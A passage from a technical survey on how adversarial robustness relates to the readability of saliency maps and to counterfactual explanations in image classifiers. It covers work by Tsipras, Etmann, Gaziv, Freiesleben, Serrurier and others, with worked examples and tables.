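Tsipras and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about adversarial training. They displayed the loss gradients of networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet after only scaling the values and clipping extreme ones. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible parts of the object. The perturbations allowed in training were small. On Restricted ImageNet, the L-infinity limit was 0.005, little more than one brightness step.

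The two groups probably disagree because they trained their networks differently, though their datasets and network designs also differed. Ross and Doshi-Velez used one-step FGSM perturbations, mixed with clean images, while Tsipras and colleagues used PGD, which finds stronger perturbations.

A second experiment by Tsipras and colleagues bears on the gap in the argument. They ran PGD on test images with budgets much larger than those used in training, to make the changes easy to see. The images made with a standard network looked like noisy copies of the originals, while those made with a robust network could often pass for pictures of another class. Both networks had the same budget, so the size of the change cannot explain the difference. Blending an original with its altered version gave a smooth series of plausible pictures.

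The group called its gradient experiments "only exploratory", and the evidence was pictures that readers had to judge for themselves. The 2020 survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* noted that claims about robust networks and human perception still rested mostly on visualisations, and that nobody had yet done an in-depth study of robust networks with human subjects.

### Shape and texture

One can also test what a network responds to without judging any pictures. Earlier work had found that standard networks recognise objects more by texture than by shape. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether adversarial training changes this. They trained 18-layer residual networks on clean images, then altered the test images in ways that spare either shape or texture:

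- style transfer repaints a photograph in the manner of a randomly chosen painting, which replaces the textures and keeps the outlines;
- saturation pushes every pixel value towards 0 or 1, which removes fine shading;
- patch shuffling cuts the image into tiles and rearranges them, which keeps the textures and destroys the shapes.

They included an "underfit" network, trained on clean images but no more accurate than some of the robust ones, to check whether low accuracy alone could explain the results. The table gives some of their figures for Caltech-256, a collection of photographs of objects. The figures for altered images cover only those that the network classified correctly before they were altered.

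| Network | Clean | Style transfer | Strongest saturation | Shuffled, 4 × 4 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.32% | 16.83% | 20.03% | 51.50% |
| Underfit | 69.04% | 9.75% | 23.08% | 33.41% |
| Adversarially trained, budget 1/255 | 79.11% | 22.07% | 34.80% | 35.03% |
| Adversarially trained, budget 8/255 | 66.41% | 19.75% | 51.91% | 20.14% |

The robust networks did better than the standard network when images lost texture and worse when they lost shape, as the view predicts. The saturation result is the clearest, because the underfit network gained almost nothing there. Part of the drop on shuffled images seems to come from lower overall accuracy, because the underfit network dropped too. The gain on style-transferred images was small, though it was larger on Tiny ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 7.25% for the standard network to between 15% and 21% for the adversarially trained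 ones. Every network misclassified most of the style-transferred images.

Much of this might be described more simply by saying that robust networks largely ignore fine detail, which would make them less sensitive to texture whether or not they recognise shapes as people do. When Zhang and Zhu kept only the coarse structure of Caltech-256 images, the standard network got 15.8% right and an adversarially trained one 71.1%. When they kept only the fine detail, the standard network got 16.5% right and the adversarially trained one 3.6%.

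The saliency maps of the robust networks were sparse and followed the outlines of objects, even on repainted images. But most of the published maps used SmoothGrad with 100 noisy copies of each image, and the plain gradients were noisier, especially for standard networks. Zhang and Zhu found an exception in networks trained against attacks that shift pixels instead of changing their values. These networks were no more resistant to PGD than standard ones, and their maps did not resemble those of PGD-trained networks. The effect of training on attacks therefore depends on the type of change that the network learns to withstand.

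### When robustness equals resemblance

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues formalized this view mathematically in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019). They proposed that a saliency map looks readable when it resembles the image, and showed that for the simplest classifiers this resemblance and robustness are the same quantity.

Take a classifier that answers with the sign of $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is fixed. Its gradient is $g = w$ everywhere, and its decision boundary, where the score is zero, passes through the origin. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the answer if $g \cdot \delta$ has the opposite sign to $g \cdot x$ and is larger in size. The best L2 step lies along $g$ and gives $|g \cdot \delta| = \|g\|\,\|\delta\|$ (all lengths here are L2 norms). So the attacker needs $\|g\|\,\|\delta\| > |x \cdot g|$, and the distance to the boundary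 is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|x \cdot g|}{\|g\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient. Etmann and colleagues call the quantity $|x \cdot g|/\|g\|$ the alignment, $\alpha(x)$. For an image of given length, it is largest when the gradient is a scaled copy of the image, or of its negative.

At the two-pixel image $(1, 0.1)$, the gradient $(1, 10)$ gives an alignment of $2/10.05 \approx 0.2$, which is also the length of the shortest successful perturbation. The more robust classifier $x_1 + 0.1x_2$ has the gradient $(1, 0.1)$, which equals the image. Its alignment is 1.005, which is the length of the image and the highest alignment that any linear classifier through the origin can have at this image.

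### Biases and many classes

Many real networks nearly have this property, even though they are not linear. In a ReLU network, each unit computes a weighted sum plus a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If all the biases are zero, multiplying the image by a positive number $a$ multiplies every logit by $a$, so $z_c(ax) = a\,z_c(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $a$ and setting $a = 1$ gives $x \cdot \nabla_x z_c(x) = z_c(x)$, so the gradient accounts for the whole logit, as in the linear case.

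With biases, one has to multiply the biases by $a$ as well for the logit to scale in the same way. Differentiating again gives the decomposition that Etmann and colleagues proved:

$$z_c(x) = x \cdot \nabla_x z_c(x) + \beta_c(x), \qquad \beta_c(x) = \sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial b_k}(x)$$

For example, a single unit with output $\max(0,\, 2x - 1)$ gives 5 at $x = 3$, which is the sum of the gradient term, $3 \times 2 = 6$, and the bias term, $-1$. The result also holds for networks with skip connections, pooling and batch normalisation (a standard rescaling of values between layers).

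The other complication is that a network usually has many classes. Let $i$ be the predicted class. For each rival $j$, the linear approximation puts the boundary at a distance of $z_i - z_j$ divided by the length of $\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_j$. The smallest of these distances is the linearised robustness, $\tilde\rho(x)$. For the rival that gives the smallest distance, write $g^\dagger = \nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_j$ and $\beta^\dagger = \beta_i - \beta_j$. Then the decomposition gives

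$$\tilde\rho(x) = \frac{|x \cdot g^\dagger + \beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|} \le \frac{|x \cdot g^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|} + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|}$$

A saliency map usually shows the gradient of the predicted class alone, $g = \nabla_x z_i$. Replacing $g^\dagger$ by $g$ in the first term adds an error, which leads to the group's second theorem:

$$\tilde\rho(x) \le \alpha(x) + \|x\|\left\|\frac{g^\dagger}{\|g^\dagger\|} - \frac{g}{\|g\|}\right\| + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|}$$

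The middle term depends on the angle between the map of one logit and the map of the difference between two logits, and the last term depends on the biases. If both terms are small, a network that is hard to fool at $x$ must have a gradient that resembles $x$.

These terms are not guaranteed to be small. A uniformly mid-grey image of 150,528 values has a length of 194. If $g$ and $g^\dagger$ are only 10 degrees apart, the middle term is already 34, while researchers often train networks for such images with an L2 budget of 3. A network could therefore be far more robust than usual and still have an alignment of zero without violating the bound. The theorem explains how robustness and alignment can be related, but experiments are needed to determine whether they are.

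### Alignment in trained networks

Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network, on ImageNet with seven different settings. They made the networks robust with the gradient penalty that Ross and Doshi-Velez used, with $\lambda$ ranging from 10 to 180,000 on MNIST and from $10^4$ to $10^7$ on ImageNet. They then attacked 1,000 images per network with a search along the loss gradient, an L2 form of PGD, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the nearest image that gets a different label.

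On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median robustness for every attack used to measure robustness. On MNIST, the median alignment also rose, but levelled off among the most robust networks.

Within a single network, the images that were harder to attack had higher alignment on MNIST, but on ImageNet no network showed a visible correlation. A more image-like map therefore does not show that one photograph is harder to attack than another. The group suggests a statistical reason why median alignment rose with robustness. On ImageNet, the median of $x \cdot g/\|g\|$ was close to zero, so the gradient resembled a photographic negative of the image about as often as it resembled the image. Alignment ignores the sign, so its median measures how widely these values spread, and the spread grew as the networks became more robust.

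The terms of the bound help explain why the datasets differ. On ImageNet, the gradient term $|x \cdot g^\dagger|$ was typically about 40% of the difference between the two logits in the least robust network and almost 100% in the most robust. The penalty seems to have made the ResNet50 behave more like a linear classifier through the origin, which would strengthen the link between robustness and alignment. On MNIST, the gradient term accounted for nearly all of the difference until the median linearised robustness reached about 2.4. Beyond that, its share fell below half, and the alignment stopped rising at about the same point.

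Etmann and colleagues also tested the linear approximation on which saliency maps rest. For one network on each dataset, they compared the linearised robustness of 1,000 images with the distance that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed to change their classification. The two were closely correlated on both datasets, even though the boundary usually lies outside the region where the network is exactly linear. So gradients at the original image contain information about how close it is to a boundary. A saliency map does not display that information, because computing the distance on ImageNet takes the logits and gradients for all 1,000 classes.

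### Why resembling the image is not the same as explaining it

Alignment is highest when the gradient is a copy of the photograph. Such a map would look very clear, but it would not show whether the network relied on the gazelle or the grass. A more useful gradient might match the image on the gazelle and be zero elsewhere. If the gazelle covers a quarter of the picture and all the pixel values have the same magnitude, this gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with the image, half the copy's score.

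Etmann and colleagues also note that the background in MNIST is black, with a value of zero, so the gradient there adds nothing to $x \cdot g$. But the absence of a stroke can be good evidence, such as the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8. A map that marks this gap has lower alignment, because the marked pixels increase only $\|g\|$.

Alignment also depends on how we encode the pixel values. If we add 1 to both pixels in the two-pixel example and subtract 11 from the score to compensate, the network produces the same outputs as before, has the same gradient $(1, 10)$ and is as easy to attack. But the image $(1, 0.1)$ becomes $(2, 1.1)$, and its alignment rises from 0.2 to 1.3.

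*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* used another measure of readability, comparing input gradients with an independent estimate of how to make an image more typical of the data. The similarity peaked at an intermediate level of robustness and then declined. Readable gradients may also contribute to robustness, since Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, made classifiers more robust by training them to have such gradients.

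### Perturbations that change what people see

The most direct test is to show people the perturbed images and ask what they see. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, did this with 119 people recruited online. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, and the person then chose one of nine kinds of animal.

The perturbations came from PGD attacks on four versions of ResNet50, a standard one and three adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The attacks used L2 budgets of up to 30. A perturbation of that size changes each pixel value by an average of about 20 out of 255 brightness steps. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2 distance, and people can still recognise an object under random noise with an L2 norm of 30.

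Perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect on people. When the perturbations came from the network trained at a budget of 3 and used the full budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack aimed for a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. As a control, the group blended each picture with a photograph of the target animal, within the same budget. People chose the target no more often for these blends than for unaltered images.

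Showing the pictures for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference. The success rate was still 55% when the starting images were other photographs found online. It was 70% when they were pure noise, although for some animals the resulting images were often unconvincing.

This is much better evidence than earlier researchers' own impressions of a few pictures. It also fills the gap in the argument, because equally large perturbations from a standard network did not change what people saw. A robust network's gradients lead towards changes that people recognise, at least when an attacker follows them for many steps. People still needed a perturbation about twice as large as a second copy of the robust network did, so the match with human vision is incomplete.

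The training budget also mattered. The network trained at a budget of 1 was much less effective than the one trained at 3. Tsipras and colleagues used an L2 budget of 1 for Restricted ImageNet, so a gradient may look recognisable to researchers at a budget too small for it to reliably guide a change that other people report. The network trained at 10 needed larger perturbations than the one trained at 3 to disrupt people's answers. Networks trained with L-infinity budgets were significantly weaker at steering people towards a target.

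The evidence is less direct for saliency maps. The attack takes many steps and ends ten times as far from the original image as the training budget of 3 allows, while a saliency map shows only the first gradient. Gaziv and colleagues did not ask anyone to read a saliency map, and they tested only one architecture.

### Transformers and image-text models

Many newer systems use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them using a mechanism called attention. Like older networks, they can be made to classify an image differently by altering it in a way that people can hardly see. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) did this to a vision transformer in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*.

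Making a transformer more robust seems to help with some explanations. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), a reproduction study, supports an earlier finding that a smoothing method called DDS makes a transformer's answers more resistant to attack and its explanations more stable. But those explanations are built from attention, so the result is only indirect evidence about input gradients.

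Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested input gradients more broadly in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*. They studied 38 models, including ordinary classifiers, models trained on images paired with text, and models that answer questions about an image in words. For a model of the last kind, they took the gradient of the loss on the model's own answer with respect to the pixels. They extracted edges from the image and from the signs of the gradient, and scored how well the two sets of edges matched. This score is similar to alignment, but it compares the positions of structures and ignores their brightness.

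When each test used ten unlabelled pictures of faces or places, this score agreed with a PGD attack on which of two models was more robust 83.7% of the time on average. Guessing would give 50%. Randomly rearranging the gradient values made the agreement much worse, so the score depends on the gradient's layout as well as its values. The score also depends heavily on which of 4,608 possible combinations of settings is used. Wang and colleagues chose the combination that spread the models' scores furthest apart, without looking at the models' robustness. Choosing with knowledge of the correct order would have raised the agreement to 97.8%.

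The link was weaker for models that answer in words. Agreement averaged 73.1%, or about seven of the ten pairs that can be formed from only five models. A method based on the linearised distance to the boundary did worse, falling from 79.4% on the classifiers to 59.2% on these models.

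## The view that a finite change explains better than a gradient

Even a readable gradient describes only the effect of an infinitely small change. Someone who asks why a photograph got the label "gazelle" usually wants to know what would have to differ for it to get another label. Suppose a bank's program turns down a loan applicant who earns £28,000. The gradient of its score shows that a higher income would help, but the applicant would find it more useful to know that £32,000 would have been enough. That is a counterfactual explanation, which describes the smallest change to the input that would have changed the answer.

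A gradient can also miss evidence altogether. Take a program that looks for horns, legs and a tail, and answers "gazelle" if it finds the horns and at least one of the other two. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ stand for horns, legs and tail, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. One smooth function that gives the right answer for all eight combinations is

$$f(x) = x_1\,(x_2 + x_3 - x_2x_3)$$

When the horns, legs and tail are all present, the gradient is $(1, 0, 0)$, so a saliency map marks only the horns. Removing just the legs or just the tail makes no difference, but removing both changes the answer. Photographs probably contain a lot of such redundant evidence, and one can find it only by changing several things at once.

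An adversarial perturbation is a finite change to an image that alters the model's answer. On this view, a suitably constrained perturbation can serve as an explanation.

### Minimal explanations and counterexamples

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, connected the two with a theorem of logic that uses no derivatives. A minimal explanation of the answer "gazelle" is a set of input values that guarantees that answer whatever the other inputs are, and stops guaranteeing it if any value is removed. A minimal counterexample is a set that guarantees a different answer in the same way.

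The three-input program has two minimal explanations, "horns and legs" and "horns and tail", and two minimal counterexamples, "no horns" and "neither legs nor tail". Every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one input, listed in the table.

| | No horns | Neither legs nor tail |
|---|---|---|
| Horns and legs | horns | legs |
| Horns and tail | horns | tail |

The theorem is that the minimal explanations are exactly the minimal sets of values that contradict every counterexample, and that the minimal counterexamples are exactly the minimal sets that contradict every explanation. So one can work out the explanations from the counterexamples alone. Contradicting "no horns" requires horns, and contradicting "neither legs nor tail" requires legs or a tail, so the two explanations are horns with legs and horns with a tail.

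The proof is short for a program like this one. If an explanation and a counterexample did not contradict each other, some input would satisfy both, and the program would have to give it two different answers. Conversely, suppose a set of values contradicts every counterexample. If an input with those values got a different answer, it would contain a counterexample that the set does not contradict, which is impossible. The set therefore guarantees the answer.

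To turn a counterexample into an attack on a photograph, an attacker changes only the values in the photograph that don't already match the counterexample. If the counterexample is "neither legs nor tail" and the photograph shows horns and legs but no tail, removing the legs is enough.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes this theorem from a later one about a single input. The later theorem connects the sets of features that must be held fixed to preserve the model's answer with the sets that must be freed to change it. It implies that a feature belongs to some minimal explanation exactly when it belongs to some minimal change. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces this later theorem back to 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems.

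*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) adds a perturbation budget and treats a minimal explanation as an irreducible reason why the model has no adversarial example within that budget. If all three features are present and an attacker can change only one, holding the horns fixed is enough to keep the model's answer the same. If the attacker can change two, one must also hold the legs or the tail fixed.

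These results are exact, but using them takes a lot of computation. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that computing a smallest explanation from the list of contrastive examples is NP-hard, although modern solvers can often do it in practice. A complete list is unrealistic for a photograph with 150,528 values. The theorems also treat all changes that alter the answer the same way, whether or not a person can make sense of them.

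### What separates a counterfactual from an attack

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, starts from the fact that one optimisation problem produces both:

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') + \lambda\, d'\!\left(f(x'),\, y_{\text{des}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the original input, $d'$ is the distance between the model's output and the desired answer $y_{\text{des}}$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Szegedy and colleagues solved a problem of this form in 2013, with $x' = x + r$. Wachter and colleagues, who brought counterfactual explanations into machine learning in 2017, called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name".

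Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, agree that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. They attribute the difference to meaning, since "income" means something to the applicant but a single pixel value means nothing to anyone. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, found conditions under which popular methods from the two fields are equivalent, and derived upper limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

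Freiesleben thinks counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ by definition, and proposes two conditions. The more important one is that an adversarial example must be misclassified. If a classifier of handwritten digits were perfect, the closest image to a given 3 that it classified as a 9 would be a real 9 that looks similar to the 3. That image is a counterfactual, but a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples because it classifies every image correctly.

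The other condition is that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original, because otherwise it may include changes that had no effect. With all three features present, removing both the horns and the legs changes the program's answer, but wrongly suggests that removing the legs was necessary. Freiesleben therefore has doubts about generating counterfactuals from a single gradient step, which does not guarantee the closest alternative. An attacker needs only an image within the budget, and may prefer one further away because such images often work on other networks too.

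The argument about the perfect classifier shows that the concepts differ, but the condition it supports depends on what people would call the new image, not on the network. If the closest ostrich-labelled image to a gazelle still looks like a gazelle to everyone, the network has misclassified it, but it is still a correct account of what would have changed the network's answer. By Freiesleben's definitions, it can be both a counterfactual and an adversarial example. It fails as an explanation because he requires a counterfactual explanation to present the change in a way a person can understand, which a picture of noise does not do. In practice, this is close to Browne and Swift's conclusion.

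The closest image with another label is usually so close that the step to it differs little from a step along the gradient. Taking a finite step therefore does not by itself solve the problem for images.

Freiesleben suggests that the distance $d$ may be part of the problem, and that one could measure it on the network's internal features instead of on pixels. He is also sceptical of this, because some internal features respond to several unrelated things. Adversarial images also look almost identical to the originals, so a distance that matched human judgement should also be small between them.

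### Limiting the change inside the network

Elliott, Law and Russell (2021), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, tried a distance of this kind. They suspected that ordinary perturbations exploit directions in which a small change grows as it passes through the layers. To block those directions, they penalised changes in the network's internal features as well as in the pixels. Let $M(x')$ be the score of the original label minus the highest score of any other, and let $C^{(l)}$ be the output of layer $l$. They minimised

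$$\left(M(x') - T\right)^2 + \lambda' \sum_{l} \left\|C^{(l)}(x') - C^{(l)}(x)\right\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|x' - x\|_2^2$$

with $T = -2$ in most tests, so that another label has to win clearly, $\lambda' = 10{,}000$ and $\lambda = 1$. For the saliency map, they squared the change at each pixel, averaged over the three colours and usually blurred the result.

Suppose the two-pixel network $x_1 + 10x_2$ first computes the features $x_1$ and $10x_2$ and then adds them. At the image $(1, 0)$, the shortest perturbation that brings the score to zero is about $(-0.01, -0.1)$. If the penalty weights a change in the features 10,000 times as heavily as the same change in the pixels, the perturbation that brings the score to zero with the smallest weighted total is about $(-0.5, -0.05)$. The penalty makes the perturbation five times as long and moves most of it to the first pixel.

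Elliott and colleagues ran several tests on standard networks of the VGG family:

- in the localisation test, they drew a box around the largest bright region, and counted an error if it did not overlap well enough with the true box;
- in the deletion test, they turned pixels grey, brightest on the map first, and measured how well the class score held up (lower is better);
- in the insertion test, they restored pixels to a blurred photograph in the same order (higher is better);
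- in the pointing game, they checked whether a single point chosen from the map lay on the object.

| Map | Localisation error | Deletion | Insertion | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | not tested | 0.19 | 0.51 | 76.3% |
| Perturbation, no feature penalty | 46% | 0.15 | 0.54 | 81.2% |
| Perturbation, feature penalty | 43% | 0.11 | 0.62 | 85.1% |
| Best other method in each test | 44% | 0.09 | 0.65 | 88.0% |

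(The deletion and insertion scores for the perturbations use the same amount of blur. Without blur, the penalised map had the best deletion score of all, 0.07, but its insertion score fell to 0.54.)

The penalty helped in every test, and the comparison with the unpenalised perturbation is the most informative. The lead over other methods in localisation is too small to mean much. The group chose which layers to penalise by trying many combinations on 1,000 images, apparently half of the test set, but ran the other methods with the settings provided.

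Even with the penalty, people could not see the perturbations. The map can therefore show where the network's answer is easiest to change, such as on the butterfly rather than the flowers around it, but not what would have to be different about the butterfly. Finite changes were attractive as a way to answer that second question.

### Accumulating perturbations over many images

In *Attack to Explain Deep Representation* (2020), Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues wanted a perturbation with visible content. They argued that a perturbation for one photograph mostly reflects that photograph's peculiarities, so they looked for a single pattern that would push many unrelated photographs towards the same class.

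Their method takes a target class such as "nail", one "seed" photograph and 256 others chosen at random. At each step, it

1. applies the current pattern to the seed and to a small batch of the others;
2. computes the loss gradients towards the target class and averages them, giving the seed half of the weight;
3. updates the pattern using running averages of these gradients, after checking whether the opposite step would work better;
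4. shrinks the pattern if its L2 norm exceeds 10.

The first stage ends when the network gives the target class an average probability of at least 0.8 across the perturbed photographs. A refinement stage then feeds the pattern itself through the network's convolutional layers, finds the regions that cause the most activity, multiplies the pattern there by five and erases the rest. The method alternates between the two stages for up to 300 steps.

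The published patterns for VGG-16, a standard network, contain shapes that people can associate with the target class. The group found such patterns in three other standard architectures. They had left photographs of the target class out of the sample, so the shapes cannot come from those photographs. They concluded that their result "drastically" weakens the claim that standard networks see differently from people.

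Averaging explains part of this. Suppose each photograph's gradient is the sum of a component that all photographs share and an unrelated component of its own. Averaging over 256 photographs preserves the shared component and shrinks the unrelated ones to about a sixteenth of their size. But it cannot remove noise that is the same for every image. For example, the two-pixel network's gradient is $(1, 10)$ everywhere, so averaging leaves it unchanged. If leftover random weights dominated the shared component in real networks, the accumulated patterns should look like noise too. These patterns contain recognisable shapes, which is some evidence against the strongest form of the artefact view.

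The evidence is mostly a selection of pictures, though. The group reports that other networks assign the patterns to the intended class with high confidence, which suggests that the patterns are not specific to one network. The measurements come mainly from robust networks, whose perturbations were already known to resemble the target class. In *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021) made 1,000 images with their method and 1,000 with an earlier one based on PGD. A robust classifier's average confidence was 0.793 for their images and 0.712 for the PGD-based ones. But they had attacked that same classifier, so the score partly measures the strength of the attack. They acknowledge that such image editing with a standard network would need "a more sophisticated external mechanism".

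This is also in tension with Gaziv and colleagues' finding that perturbations from a standard network barely affect what people see. But they made each perturbation for one photograph and showed it on that photograph, while these patterns appear alone and magnified. People may recognise a nail in a pattern that would not make them see one if it were added to a photograph.

An accumulated pattern also differs from a saliency map in that it shows what the network associates with nails in general. It does not explain why one particular photograph got the label "nail", or which part of it would have to change.

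### Training the network so that one gradient does everything

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Explainable Properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, put the constraint into the network. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than the distance its input moves:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \|x - x'\|_2$$

If such a network gives an image a score of 3 and the boundary between two classes is at zero, no perturbation shorter than 3 can change the predicted class.

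The training loss comes from optimal transport, the problem of moving one pile of material onto another with the least total effort. Here the piles are the images of the two classes. By a classical theorem, the least average distance the material must move equals the largest gap that any 1-Lipschitz function can produce between its average scores on the two classes. Serrurier and colleagues trained networks to maximise this gap, with an added term that penalises images on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it.

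With the images $(1, 0.1)$ and $(-1, -0.1)$, the best linear score of this kind is the robust classifier from before, $x_1 + 0.1x_2$, divided by 1.005 so that its gradient has length 1. The score of the first image is then its distance to the boundary, and the gradient there points directly away from the second image. An attacker who starts at the first image and moves against the gradient reaches the boundary after a distance of 1.005 and the second image after another 1.005. The gradient is therefore the saliency map, and its reverse is the direction of both the best attack and a real example of the other class. Serrurier and colleagues proved that this holds more generally for the ideal solution of their training problem, and reported that the resulting maps are less noisy than those of ordinary networks.

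The path may explain less for photographs than it does here. Optimal transport with ordinary distance moves every pixel value in a straight line, so the halfway point between a gazelle and an ostrich is an overlay of the two images. This is a valid route between the classes, but most people wouldn't call it the smallest meaningful change to a gazelle.

### Whether the constraint supplies the structure

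All three methods add something to the plain attack, which makes their results look better. The picture may therefore show the effect of the addition rather than what the network relies on.

In the two-pixel example, the objection is clearly right about the feature penalty. The network still responds ten times as strongly to the second pixel, but the map now shows the first pixel as more important. This is an improvement if the second pixel never varies in real images, but it hides evidence if that pixel helps predict the label. The choice of layers also affects the results. In tests by Elliott and colleagues, localisation errors ranged from 42.5% to 57.4% depending on which layers they penalised.

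Two of their results address this objection. Without the penalty, the perturbation still located objects with an error of 46%, so the penalty sharpens a signal that was already there. They also replaced the trained weights with untrained ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. The maps drifted from the object to other objects and textured areas, and had mostly vanished by the time the early layers were random. This shows that the maps depend on training, but it can't separate the classifier's effect from the penalty's, because the penalty uses the same layers and changes with them.

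Jalwana and colleagues reply that their refinement stage uses only the network and the pattern, with no outside assumptions about what images look like. The stage uses no outside data, but convolutional layers are built to respond to local shapes, and keeping only the active regions will favour patterns with such shapes. Later work by Akhtar and colleagues gives a better answer. They computed perturbations that move a whole class of photographs to another class, without the refinement stage or any limit on the norm. Features of the target class still appeared, repeated across the pattern. Running the method on a network with random weights would test how much the architecture contributes.

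The objection applies less to 1-Lipschitz networks, because the constraint shapes the classifier itself and the saliency map is its unmodified gradient. The network therefore responds to any structure the map shows. But as with adversarial training, the map cannot explain a standard network's decision.

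## Why robust networks have cleaner gradients, and whether the reverse holds

Serrurier and colleagues built a limit on the gradient into their networks, so the clean saliency maps were not very surprising. Adversarial training sets no such limit. It only trains a network to label perturbed images correctly, and nobody designed it to make saliency maps cleaner.

A saliency map may be called "clean" because it is sparse, with a few bright pixels and the rest nearly black, or because it shows recognisable parts of the object. A map can be sparse but unrecognisable, like scattered specks, or recognisable but not sparse, like a faint copy of the whole photograph. One explanation for the cleaner maps of robust networks, based on the norm of the attack, accounts mainly for sparsity, while another, based on the data manifold, accounts mainly for recognisable structure.

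### An attack inside the loss

The effect of the attack's norm is easiest to see in logistic regression. Let the correct label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let the model's score be $w\cdot x+b$. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-y(w\cdot x+b)})$, which rises as $y(w\cdot x+b)$ falls. An attacker with an L-infinity budget can lower that quantity by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, by taking the sign step. The loss under the worst attack is therefore exactly

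$$\log\left(1+e^{-y(w\cdot x+b)\,+\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\right)$$

The saliency map of this model is the list of values $|w_i|$, so adversarial training penalises the total brightness of the map.

The derivative with respect to a single weight shows why this favours sparse maps. If $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label on the attacked image, the derivative is

$$q\left(\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i) - y\,x_i\right)$$

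Gradient descent moves the weight in the opposite direction. The term $y\,x_i$ builds up the weight of a pixel that tends to agree with the label. The term with $\varepsilon$ pulls the weight towards zero, and the pull is just as strong when the weight is tiny. If a pixel's average agreement with the label, weighted by $q$, stays below $\varepsilon$, its weight goes to zero. In the two-pixel images whose second pixel was always 0.1 or −0.1, any budget above 0.1 removes the second pixel from the map.

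With an L2 budget, the penalty is $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, and the pull on a weight is $q\,\varepsilon\,w_i/\|w\|_2$. This pull weakens as the weight shrinks, so weak pixels keep small weights rather than zero weights. In general, the penalty uses the dual of the attack's norm, which determines the attacker's gain.

The penalty also differs from an ordinary L1 penalty because it is inside the loss. Once the model is confident about attacked images as well as clean ones, $q$ is close to zero and the penalty almost stops pulling the weights toward zero.

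Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, gave a theoretical argument for sparsity in linear classifiers. They also found that training deep networks against L-infinity attacks makes their explanations sparser. For a deep network the penalty is only approximate. With a small budget, adversarial training minimises

$$L(x,y) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_1$$

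up to an error of order $\varepsilon^2$. A classifier needs some gradient to tell the classes apart, and under an L1 penalty the cheapest way to get it is to rely on the few pixels that differ most between them.

### Choosing the penalty to shape the map

If the attack determines the penalty, one can start from the map one wants and work back to the attack. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, replaced the fixed budget with a cost $h(\delta)$ that the attacker has to pay. To first order,

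$$\max_\delta\left[L(x+\delta,y)-h(\delta)\right] \approx L(x,y) + \max_\delta\left[\delta\cdot\nabla_x L - h(\delta)\right] = L(x,y) + h^*(\nabla_x L)$$

where $h^*$, the Fenchel conjugate of $h$, is the penalty on the gradient.

Suppose the attacker can change each pixel value by up to $\varepsilon_1$ freely, but a larger change $\delta_i$ subtracts $(|\delta_i|-\varepsilon_1)^2/4\varepsilon_2$ from the attacker's gain. If the derivative at a pixel is $g_i > 0$, the best change is $\varepsilon_1 + 2\varepsilon_2 g_i$, and the net gain is $\varepsilon_1 g_i + \varepsilon_2 g_i^2$. Summed over all pixels, the net gain is the elastic net, a standard mixture of an L1 penalty and a squared L2 penalty. The L1 part makes the map sparse, and the squared part is meant to make the pattern steadier from one training run to the next. Limiting the L2 length of the change within each patch gives a group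 penalty, which favours maps with a few bright patches instead of isolated pixels.

Gong and colleagues trained EfficientNet classifiers on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They measured sparsity by the Gini index, which is zero when all entries have the same size and approaches 100% when a single entry dominates. They also used DiffROAR, which removes either the pixels a map ranks highest or those it ranks lowest, and compares how well the remaining pixels predict the label in each case. A higher score means the map is better at finding useful pixels. The table shows some of the settings they tried.

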